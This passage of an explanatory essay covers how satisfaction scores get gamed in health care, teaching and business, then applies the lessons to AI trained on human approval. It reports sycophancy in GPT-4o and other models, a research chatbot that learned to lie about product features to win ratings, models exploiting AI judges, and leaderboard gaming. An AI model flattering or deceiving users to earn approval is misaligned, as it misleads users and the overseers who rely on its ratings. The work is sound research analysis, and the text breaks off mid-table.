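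GPs still collect patients' opinions for revalidation, the regular check that allows British doctors to keep practising. *GPAQ-R* recommends 30 questionnaires per doctor, and 50 if the first results raise concern. Some questions are useless even for revalidation. For example, more than 99% of patients said they would be happy to see the same GP again, so that question would need over 300 replies to reach a reliability of just 0.7.

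### Doctors' bonuses in America

American hospitals, medical groups and insurers design their own bonuses for doctors, and little published evidence shows what happens to patients when one of them drops satisfaction from the formula. The evidence on adding it is somewhat better. Patients' reports of care improved steadily over five years at Health Plus of Michigan while it paid doctors for performance, and also improved in Massachusetts after an insurer introduced incentives, according to *Using Patient‐Reported Information to Improve Clinical Practice*.

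These results are only weak grounds for caution about taking scores out of pay, because neither example has a comparison group. Hospital scores also rose after Medicare began paying for them, but Papanicolas and colleagues found that they rose about as fast at hospitals outside the scheme. The same article says that incentives have to be large enough for doctors to notice and that doctors need help interpreting the feedback. Larger incentives would also give doctors more reason to plead for high scores and write needless prescriptions.

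### Frontline staff and the Net Promoter Score

Reichheld, who invented the Net Promoter Score, advises companies not to tie frontline employees' pay to it. He wanted staff to hear from unhappy customers and fix their problems, and score-based bonuses discourage that.

His alternative measure of a company's success, "earned growth", uses the accounts instead of a survey. It counts the revenue that comes from returning customers and from the people they recommend the company to. Suppose a company had sales of $100 million last year. This year the same customers spend $95 million, after allowing for those who left, and new customers spend $25 million, including $15 million from people who came on a recommendation:

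earned growth = 95 + 15 − 100 = $10 million, or 10%

Total sales grew by 20%, so the company earned half its growth from satisfied customers and bought the rest with advertising or discounts.

Staff can't raise this figure by begging for a 10, but they could still inflate it. Someone has to ask new customers why they came, and an employee could tick "recommendation" for all of them. A company whose customers can't easily leave could raise its earned growth by increasing prices. The figure is also a poor basis for an individual's bonus, because one cashier has almost no effect on it.

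One of Reichheld's examples was First Republic, a Californian bank with devoted customers. Regulators closed it in May 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had pleased its wealthy clients partly by offering cheap mortgages, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customer loyalty can show that a company treats its customers well, but it doesn't show whether the company can afford to do so.

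The American bank Wells Fargo changed its branch workers' pay in 2017, after staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. It dropped the targets, made more of the pay fixed and gave more weight to the branch's joint results. It also added customer feedback to the bonus, which partly replaced one number that staff could game with another, though the larger fixed salary and the team element should limit the damage.

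Companies that have removed Net Promoter Scores from frontline pay have published little about what happened to service afterwards. Reichheld's advice therefore rests mainly on his long experience and on the many examples of staff pleading for high scores. Those examples show that staff game the score when it affects their pay, but not how much honest effort a company loses when it takes the bonus away.

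### Giving patients and students more power over money and careers

Some governments are now attaching more consequences to satisfaction scores. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3345.452* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires student evaluations to count for at least 25% of the teaching part of a public university lecturer's annual review. State officials write a minimum set of questions, which under *Section 3345.451* (2025) must include whether the lecturer creates a classroom atmosphere "free of political, racial, gender, and religious bias". This is an overall judgement on a contentious subject, and a lecturer can lower the risk of a bad answer by avoiding the subject. Ohio's universities could at least record whether courses change after the law, which Ryerson, Southern California and Oregon don't appear to have done.

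England plans to let patients decide directly whether a hospital is paid in full for their treatment. The government's ten-year health plan, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future* (2025), calls the scheme Patient Power Payments. Patients would say whether the NHS should pay a percentage of the treatment's price to the provider or divert it to a regional fund for improving services. A pilot in some gynaecology services is due in 2026–27, with recommendations expected in early 2028, according to Picker's *Patient Power Payments* (2026).

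In the pilot, any withheld money will go towards improving the same service. This makes the penalty milder, because the service loses control over the money but keeps some of the benefit. Picker, the charity that runs several national patient surveys, points out that some satisfied patients may withhold the payment because they like the idea of an improvement fund, while some dissatisfied ones may not want to take money from the NHS.

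Picker also asks whether patients who are angry with their GP might punish the hospital, and whether patients may worry that withholding money will affect their future care. Campaigners could organise people to withhold payments from a particular provider, which Picker calls "brigading". And if each hospital collects answers in its own way, the payments may reward the method instead of good care, as can happen with the Friends and Family Test.

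The scheme could avoid the worst fault of the GPs' formula. If each patient controls only a share of the price of her own treatment, one more dissatisfied patient in a hundred affects 1% of the money at stake, whereas a change of one percentage point affected 5% in the GP example above.

But the designers must decide what happens when a patient doesn't answer. Suppose a quarter of patients reply and 40% of those withhold the payment. The hospital loses 10% of the money at stake if silence counts as approval, and 40% if only the replies count. Under the first rule, the hospital would make more money if fewer unhappy patients replied, so someone else should send out the question.

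## Less pressure on the score, or a better score

Ohio is giving student ratings more influence over lecturers' careers, while Ryerson and Oregon have reduced their influence. Economic theory offers some help in choosing between these policies. How strongly an institution should reward a score depends on how easily people can game it and how much of their work it leaves out.

### Work that nobody measures

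Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of what each worker produces and a bonus would make people work harder. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. If a school pays teachers by test results, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The harder it is to measure those other tasks, the smaller the bonus on the measured one should be.

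Paying no bonus is sometimes best. Suppose a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he works carefully, and a careless job is worthless however quickly he finishes. Any bonus for speed will lead the builder to neglect care entirely, because only the time he spends on speed earns him more money. With a fixed price, he has no reason to favour either and will divide his time as the homeowner asks.

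This result relies on two assumptions. The builder must be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is also plausible for nurses and teachers. An hour on one task must leave him with less energy for the other. If doing one task well instead helps with the other, a stronger bonus makes sense. A nurse who explains medicines well, which HCAHPS covers, may notice sooner when a drug is causing harm, which the survey doesn't cover.

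Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another person on a fixed wage. A hospital could do this with appointment booking, but hardly with bedside care.

George Baker's model from the same period leads to a similar conclusion. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the measure tracks a worker's real contribution better in some situations than in others, so she puts her effort where it raises the measure. For example, a call-centre worker who can guess which customers will answer the survey may save her patience for them.

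Managers can use their own judgement to reward unmeasured work, but workers have to trust them to pay what they promised. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that a more accurate objective measure can sometimes justify giving more weight to managers' judgement. The better measure makes the working relationship more valuable to the firm, which then has more to lose by breaking its promise.

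### A worked example with gaming

Bonuses can also encourage people to manipulate the measure. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best bonus then balances the extra real work it encourages against the waste from manipulation. A small model can show this tradeoff.

A worker chooses an amount of real effort, a, and an amount of gaming, g. Her score is a + λg, where λ is the number of points that one unit of gaming adds. Her employer pays her w for each point. Effort and gaming each cost her half their square, so each extra unit is harder than the last. She therefore chooses a and g to maximise

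w(a + λg) − a²/2 − g²/2

The solution is a = w and g = λw, so doubling the reward doubles both the real work and the gaming.

If each unit of real effort is worth 1 to patients or customers and each unit of gaming does harm h, the net benefit is

a − hg − a²/2 − g²/2 = w(1 − hλ) − (1 + λ²)w²/2

The payment cancels out because the worker gains what the employer spends. Suppose gaming raises the score as easily as real effort does (λ = 1) and a unit of gaming does half as much harm as a unit of effort does good (h = 0.5).

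| | Reward (w) | Real effort | Gaming | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong reward, easily gamed score (λ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Weaker reward, same score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Strong reward, better score (λ = 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Moderate reward, better score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.225 |

Here a strong reward on the easily gamed score is worse than no reward. Either weakening the reward or using a better score makes a reward better than none, and doing both works best.

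The best reward is (1 − hλ) / (1 + λ²), which rises from 0.25 to 0.6 when the score becomes half as easy to game. An institution that cuts a bonus because its survey is easy to game should therefore raise the bonus part of the way back after fixing the survey. If it left the reward at 0.25, the net benefit would be only 0.148. The two remedies complement each other, because a better score justifies a stronger reward, and improving the score is worth more when more depends on it. But their benefits overlap, because fixing the survey already removes much of the gaming. Cutting the reward to its best level adds 0.56 to the net benefit before the repair and only 0.10 after it.

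If hλ is 1 or more, the best reward is zero. When gaming raises the score as easily as real effort does, this means that a unit of gaming does at least as much harm as a unit of effort does good. Prescribing needless opioids to please patients could meet that condition. Pleading for a 10 mostly wastes time, so h is close to zero and the best reward is about 0.5, which is lower than it would be without gaming.

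Several assumptions affect these numbers:

- **Unpaid effort.** The worker does nothing without a reward. If she would do some work anyway, every row of the table improves by the same amount and the best reward stays the same, unless the bonus weakens her own motivation.
- **Luck.** The score contains no chance. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if workers dislike risk, a noisier score calls for a smaller reward. This is one argument against the English GPs' pay formula, which magnified small survey errors.
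- **Steady growth in gaming.** If staff don't think cheating is worth the risk until a lot of money is at stake, a modest bonus may cause no gaming and a slightly larger one may cause a great deal.
- **Identical workers.** Everyone games to the same extent, so the gaming doesn't distort comparisons between people.

### Getting better information by relying on it less

In practice some people plead for a good score and others won't. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked how much weight a decision-maker should give a score if she wants only to judge people accurately and knows that some are better at gaming it than others.

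In their model, a person's score is their true quality plus their gaming, which grows with the weight, b, that the decision-maker puts on the score. She then judges people by b times the score, plus a constant. In the simplest case, people differ as much in gaming ability as in quality, and the two are unrelated. The average squared error in her judgements is then

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little credit for real quality. The second is the error from giving credit for gaming, which a higher weight increases both by causing more gaming and by rewarding it more.

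| Weight on the score | Variation in scores due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A decision-maker who studies data from before anyone had a reason to game the score will give it a weight of 1. People then start gaming it, and her judgements become no better than if she had ignored the score. If she keeps correcting the weight using new data, she will eventually settle at 0.68, where the weight matches the quality of the data people produce in response to it.

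She can still do better by choosing a weight of 0.59, which cuts the error by about 9%. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely reduces accuracy on the existing data, but people game the score less and the next scores are more informative.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to. At that weight, 74% of the variation in scores reflects quality, so an analyst would advise raising the weight to 0.74. If she agrees, people will learn to expect the higher weight and the gaming will return. An agency such as CMS can fix a weight in a regulation, but a promotion committee can't easily prove that it has kept a promise to give ratings little weight.

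The gain from this restraint is usually modest. When gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the best weight is at most about a fifth below the weight that repeated correction would produce. Restraint may also be impossible where many institutions compete. Frankel and Kartik expect a single college among many to use admission test scores as fully as it can, because ignoring useful information would put it at a disadvantage.

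They also suggest reducing the weight most on the measures easiest to manipulate. CMS similarly cut the weight of members' opinions in the Star Ratings, though for other reasons. Frankel and Kartik's result can reverse if the decision-maker also wants people to work harder, because a lower weight discourages effort as well as gaming.

Even if everyone games the scores equally, a ranking can fail when the scale has a maximum. If every ward persuades all its patients to answer "Always", the scores are identical and can't be used to rank the wards.

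### Matching the remedy to the failure

Reducing pressure on a score helps with some kinds of Goodhart effect more than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds, which often occur together. The examples and remedies below apply that scheme to satisfaction scores.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | The top ward falls back the next year | More replies, several years of data, statistical shrinkage towards the average |
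| Extremal | The usual link between score and goal fails at extreme values | Listening raises a doctor's score to 90%, and only granting every request raises it further | Pay for reaching a good level and nothing for the last few points |
| Causal | Raising the score leaves the goal unchanged | Well-staffed wards have happier and healthier patients, but teaching nurses the survey's phrases only raises the score | Test whether changes that raise the score also improve outcomes |
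| Adversarial | People use the score for their own ends | A firm leaves angry customers off its survey list | Outside control of the survey, less pressure |

Tying less pay to a score reduces the harm from its errors but doesn't remove the luck from it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional errors seem the easiest to correct, because a statistician can allow for chance. Extremal errors are harder to foresee, since the link between the score and actual satisfaction may fail suddenly when people push the score further than anyone has seen before.

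El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that pushing a measure ever higher eventually becomes useless when very large gaps between the measure and the goal are rare enough, and can do harm when they are more common. Capping the reward is therefore a sensible precaution when nobody knows how the measure behaves at extreme values.

### When a private score became public

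Frankel and Kartik's argument relies on scores becoming less informative as more depends on them. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) observed this at a large online labour market, where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer publicly rates the freelancer from one to five stars and can add a comment. The platform hides ratings until both sides have rated or 14 days have passed, as Airbnb did in its experiment.

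The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% by 2016. Freelancers might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues trained a program on early comments to predict star ratings from their wording, then applied it to later comments. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars in 2006 to 4.86 in 2016, but the program predicted an average of only 4.25 from the 2016 comments, so about two-thirds of the increase was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

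The platform also asked employers for a private rating, and told them that neither freelancers nor other employers would see it. At first it asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the same freelancer four stars or more. In June 2014 it switched to the Net Promoter Score's 0 to 10 question. Over the following months, private scores fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly.

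In March 2015 the platform began publishing each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after five new scores, so freelancers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. Scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Across 899,842 contracts, the gap between actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by 0.134 points. Filippas and colleagues prefer an estimate that compares scores from the same employer and leaves out very frequent users. By that estimate, the gap widened by 0.068 points at once and by another 0.011 each month, or about 0.2 after a year.

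This change is small on a ten-point scale, but it was still growing. The platform switched everyone at once, so the written comments are the only benchmark. If employers' comments also became kinder, the true inflation was larger.

Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, because their scores were nearly anonymous. Filippas and colleagues concluded that employers didn't want to damage a freelancer's prospects. They acknowledged another possibility, that freelancers started telling employers how much the score mattered or offered to make up for bad work in return for a better score. Either way, inflation can lead to more inflation, because once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating does more damage and the next employer is more reluctant to give one.

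An outside survey firm wouldn't have prevented this, because the people who changed their behaviour were the raters. Anonymity, which HCAHPS also gives patients, doesn't remove their sympathy for staff, so a patient who knows that a nurse's bonus depends on the survey may still hold back a complaint. Filippas and colleagues point out that product ratings, where a bad review hurts no one the reviewer has met, tend to be lower and more varied. If the same applies to health care, scores for whole hospitals should inflate less than scores for named doctors.

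### What lower pressure costs

The private scores were more candid, but other employers couldn't use them to avoid bad freelancers. Likewise, in Frankel and Kartik's example, giving the data zero weight makes the data perfect but the judgements useless. Publishing scores can also improve service, as it seems to have done at eBay when sellers could no longer threaten buyers with bad ratings.

Lowering the pressure loses the most benefit when the score is sound. In the worked example, if nobody can game the score (λ = 0), the best reward is 1, which gives a net benefit of 0.5. An institution that cautiously sets the reward at 0.25 gets only 0.22. The opposite mistake loses twice as much, because a reward of 1 on the easily gamed score gives −0.5, while 0.25 would have given 0.0625. If the institution considers the two cases equally likely, its best reward is 0.5.

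Some rewards produce so little effort that removing them would lose almost nothing. Medicare's bonus for patient experience may be one, since the hospitals that received it improved no faster than the others.

An institution can find out whether it needs less pressure on the score or a better score by changing the reward in only some units. For example, a hospital group could halve the satisfaction bonus in randomly chosen hospitals for two years. In the worked example, real effort accounts for 1 / (1 + λ²) of any change in the score, which is half when λ is 1 and 80% when it is 0.5. If scores fall in the chosen hospitals but complaints, readmissions and the tone of patients' comments stay the same, the bonus was mostly encouraging gaming, and the group can cut it everywhere. If those measures get worse too, it should restore the bonus and spend its money on a better survey.

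## Which remedies carry over to AI trained on human approval

Most of the remedies hospitals and universities have tried have close counterparts in AI training, and researchers have tested several of them under better conditions than any hospital could arrange. A company that trains an AI system on people's approval can change the reward, retrain the system and compare the two versions, whereas a hospital group that halves a satisfaction bonus may wait years to learn the effect.

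### How approval becomes a reward

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Developers then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

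The reward model's score is a proxy, and models that learn from it may please people without helping them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.

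### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

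OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

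The company didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change could have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer leads by 0.72 to 0.66 if users' ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer leads by about 0.71 to 0.66 if they count for 35%. The ranking changes at about 29%, much as Northside overtook Southside once satisfaction counted for enough.

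OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's own expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. The user trial was a poor check on the new signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well in it.

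OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over bad behaviour even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would heavily weight long-term satisfaction instead. Most of these changes resemble remedies used by universities and hospitals: a minimum standard, expert review and delayed ratings. Both posts appeared within days of the rollback, too early to show whether the changes worked.

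### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Yang and colleagues found that much of models' sycophancy arises before training on human preferences, the stage most researchers have blamed. They used three families of small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it spared users' feelings when they described personal dilemmas.

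After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, the score stayed the same or fell.

Human approval may still have played a part in the earlier stage. OpenAI says it takes the example answers for fine-tuning from humans or existing models, and an existing model trained on approval could pass on its flattery through those answers. The three families are also much smaller than commercial systems, and a company that adds live ratings from its users, as OpenAI did, may see a larger effect. Even so, perfectly repairing the ratings would probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

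Current AI models still often flatter users or give in to them. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in September 2026. Another AI model played a user who kept pressing for agreement over ten turns. In 390 such conversations, the rate at which the tested model gave in or flattered too much ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 and 27.4% for GPT-6-Astra to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so everyday rates are probably lower.

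The result depends heavily on the test's format. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran an older kind of sycophancy test on several recent models, and 22 of its 24 results were 0%. In the longer conversations, 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply. Short tests now do little to distinguish one model from another, just as a survey on which every patient answers "Always" can't distinguish one hospital ward from another.

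### Taking length and cheerfulness out of the score

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A regression turns the votes into a strength for each model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

Long answers with plenty of formatting tend to win. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that then ran the site added style to the equation, much as CMS adds patients' age and health:

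log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + g × difference in style

The length difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates g from the votes. After LMSYS put all the style measures on a common scale, g was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, a length difference of one unit on that scale would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

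The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In 2025 Arena extended its correction for formatting to cover emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and models known for an expressive style, such as Grok-3, fell in the ranking once the regression adjusted for that style. Since May 2026 the site has also corrected for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation had come from the same company.

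This remedy is more like the University of Washington's correction for grades than case-mix adjustment, because a developer can make a model's answers longer but a hospital can't choose its patients' ages. Elliott's rule allows adjusting for something the provider controls only if it raises the score without improving the service, and length sometimes improves an answer. LMSYS gave the example of a model that shows its reasoning, which may make the answer both longer and better. The regression doesn't show how much of a longer answer's advantage comes from its being better.

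AI developers could settle that question more easily than a university could, because they can have a model write the same content at two lengths and show each voter one of them at random. LMSYS said it wanted to run trials of this kind. The answer may depend on what the model is used for. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the style correction by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there.

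AI models may have mode effects too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four models' responses to identical prompts in their consumer apps and through the programming interface that developers use. Most researchers test models through the programming interface, so a sycophancy score may not describe how a model behaves in the app.

### Twenty-seven private entries

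In April 2025 Meta put an experimental version of its Llama 4 model on Arena, where it ranked second. When the official version appeared, users noticed that it lacked the long, emoji-filled answers that had won the votes, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

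Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes on 243 models and found that Arena let developers publish only the scores they liked. Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third.

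Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if the models are identical. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, estimating a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each and saying that it disappears as new votes arrive.

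New votes remove the luck from a variant's score, but they can't remove a real difference in charm. If a developer tests 27 variants and releases the one with the most cheerful tone, that variant will keep its advantage because voters do prefer it.

Access to the data also matters, because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the test had only 500 fixed questions and used an AI judge. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and several of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

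Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adopt some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score and allow no withdrawals | Developers receive unreleased models' scores privately and may withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
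| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No quota; Arena may retire models that are outdated, unavailable, or worse and dearer than others |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models; the regression corrects for the difference |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has added its own rules. A developer who gets a model scored just before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and must keep it available for at least 30 days. Scores based on votes cast before a model's release carry a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. Since September 2025 the site has also thrown out votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

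These rules resemble those for HCAHPS, but they lack the most important one, which stops a hospital from dropping a quarter's results that it dislikes. A developer on Arena could test 27 versions of a model and report only the best. Arena's voters also choose to take part and write their own questions, so they are not a random sample of the people who use AI.

### Checklists in place of one preference

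Hospitals replaced "How satisfied were you?" with questions about what happened. The AI counterpart is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to use the weighted score as the training reward.

Suppose a user feels dizzy and wants to stop taking blood-pressure tablets. The rubric might give 5 points for telling her to speak to her doctor before stopping, 3 for listing symptoms that need urgent help and 2 for asking about the dose. A warm reply that supports her decision without mentioning her doctor, but meets the other two criteria, would get 5 points out of 10. A rater asked only which answer was better might have preferred it.

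Specific criteria also show developers what to fix. Pulipaka and colleagues had an AI judge check each conversation against ten rules. With ordinary instructions, the eight models gave in to pressure without new evidence in 33% of the sycophancy conversations, weighed evidence unfairly in 18%, and praised or blamed excessively in 16%. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, the rate of giving in to pressure fell to 5%.

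Training a model on rubric scores is riskier than rewarding a nurse for patients' experience reports, because the model can learn to produce phrases that satisfy the judge without giving better answers. Citing Goodhart's law, Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers against training on scores from their judge, and they released the test only for measuring finished models.

Scores for different criteria can also be less independent than they look when one judge gives them all at once. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of 8,830 answers, found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and inaccuracy in Google's Gemini models. But one AI judge gave both scores at once, and 94% of the inaccuracy scores were at the lowest possible value. A general negative judgment of some answers may have affected both scores, just as a student who dislikes a teacher may also give her handwriting low marks.

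### Rating the advice after the purchase

Students' opinions of their teachers hardly change in the years after a course, while shoppers can change their minds about a chatbot within minutes of finding out whether its advice was true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a chatbot that helps customers choose between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. They measured each customer's outcome with a score called utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

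When researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given immediately after each conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to lie, for example by claiming that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), another AI model simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the television wasn't 8K. The rating came after that. The raters in training were AI models too, so Liang and colleagues then tried both chatbots on 200 people, half with each:

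| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings didn't distinguish the honest chatbot from the dishonest one. Delaying the rating worked here because the customer had learned something decisive by then, like a patient who finds out whether her new hip works. Graduates who rate a lecturer years later may have learned nothing comparable.

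Simulation avoids the main weakness of patient-reported outcome measures, since nobody has to wait a year or chase missing replies. The simulated outcome can be imperfect as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

But the simulator had a list of features to check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Nobody has such a list for the effects of a year of advice about a marriage. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated, multi-stage situations will need better simulations. Outside shopping, the benefit for sycophancy was also small. On a separate test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667.

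### Experts and AI judges

Ordinary raters often can't tell whether an answer is right. Liang and colleagues list limited time, incomplete information and lack of expertise among the causes of bad feedback. Developers can hire specialists and use an AI model to point out possible errors for a person to check. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI already had experts who noticed that something was wrong, but it chose a favourable number over their doubts. A promotion committee faces the same choice when a colleague's report contradicts the student ratings.

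Experts also disagree with one another, as colleagues who observe lecturers do. Pulipaka and colleagues had people score conversations using the same rules as their AI judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on sycophancy was 0.60 between two people and 0.75 between the AI judge and people. On conversations set aside for a final check, the judge's agreement with people was 0.63.

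An AI judge is therefore about as consistent as a person and can read every conversation, but it is much worse at providing a second opinion. When four colleagues each visit a class, their errors partly cancel out because their tastes differ. Four copies of one AI judge have the same blind spots, and a model trained against that judge will tend to learn to exploit them.

### Rewards that a computer can check

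Some tasks can be scored without asking for anyone's opinion. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one, or whether software passes its tests, and give a reward of 1 or 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats this kind of check as a rubric with a single criterion.

These rewards correspond to learning gains and health outcomes but are easier to compare fairly. Models can be scored on the same tasks, so there is no case mix to adjust for. Flattery also cannot raise the reward, at least on the tasks these rewards cover.

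They don't seem to cure flattery elsewhere. Two of the families that Yang and colleagues studied went through a further stage of training on checkable rewards after preference training. Their sycophancy rose in five of six comparisons:

| Test | OLMo 3, before and after | Tülu 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
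| Spares the user's feelings | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Most of these changes are too small to mean much, but the rise of almost 12 points in OLMo 3 is hard to dismiss. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured work suggests one reason. Rewarding correct answers gives a model no credit for disagreeing with a user about politics, so that stage of training does nothing to maintain that habit.

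A binary reward also ignores how the model reached its answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes work that penalises faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also reports that training on both checkable rewards and rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

Measures of behaviour can fail in ways their designers don't expect. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking based partly on what people do when AI agents work for them, such as downloading the finished file or expressing disapproval. One of its measures counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 16 would score 80%, while one that made only two and fixed one would score 50%. Arena changed the method in September so that getting things right the first time also counts.

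### Truth and warmth in the same score

OpenAI's update was a composite that went wrong because approval gained too much weight. Reducing sycophancy as far as possible would be a mistake too. Pulipaka and colleagues scored models separately on whether they acknowledged what users felt, and found that instructions to put accuracy first made them colder:

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
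|---|---|---|
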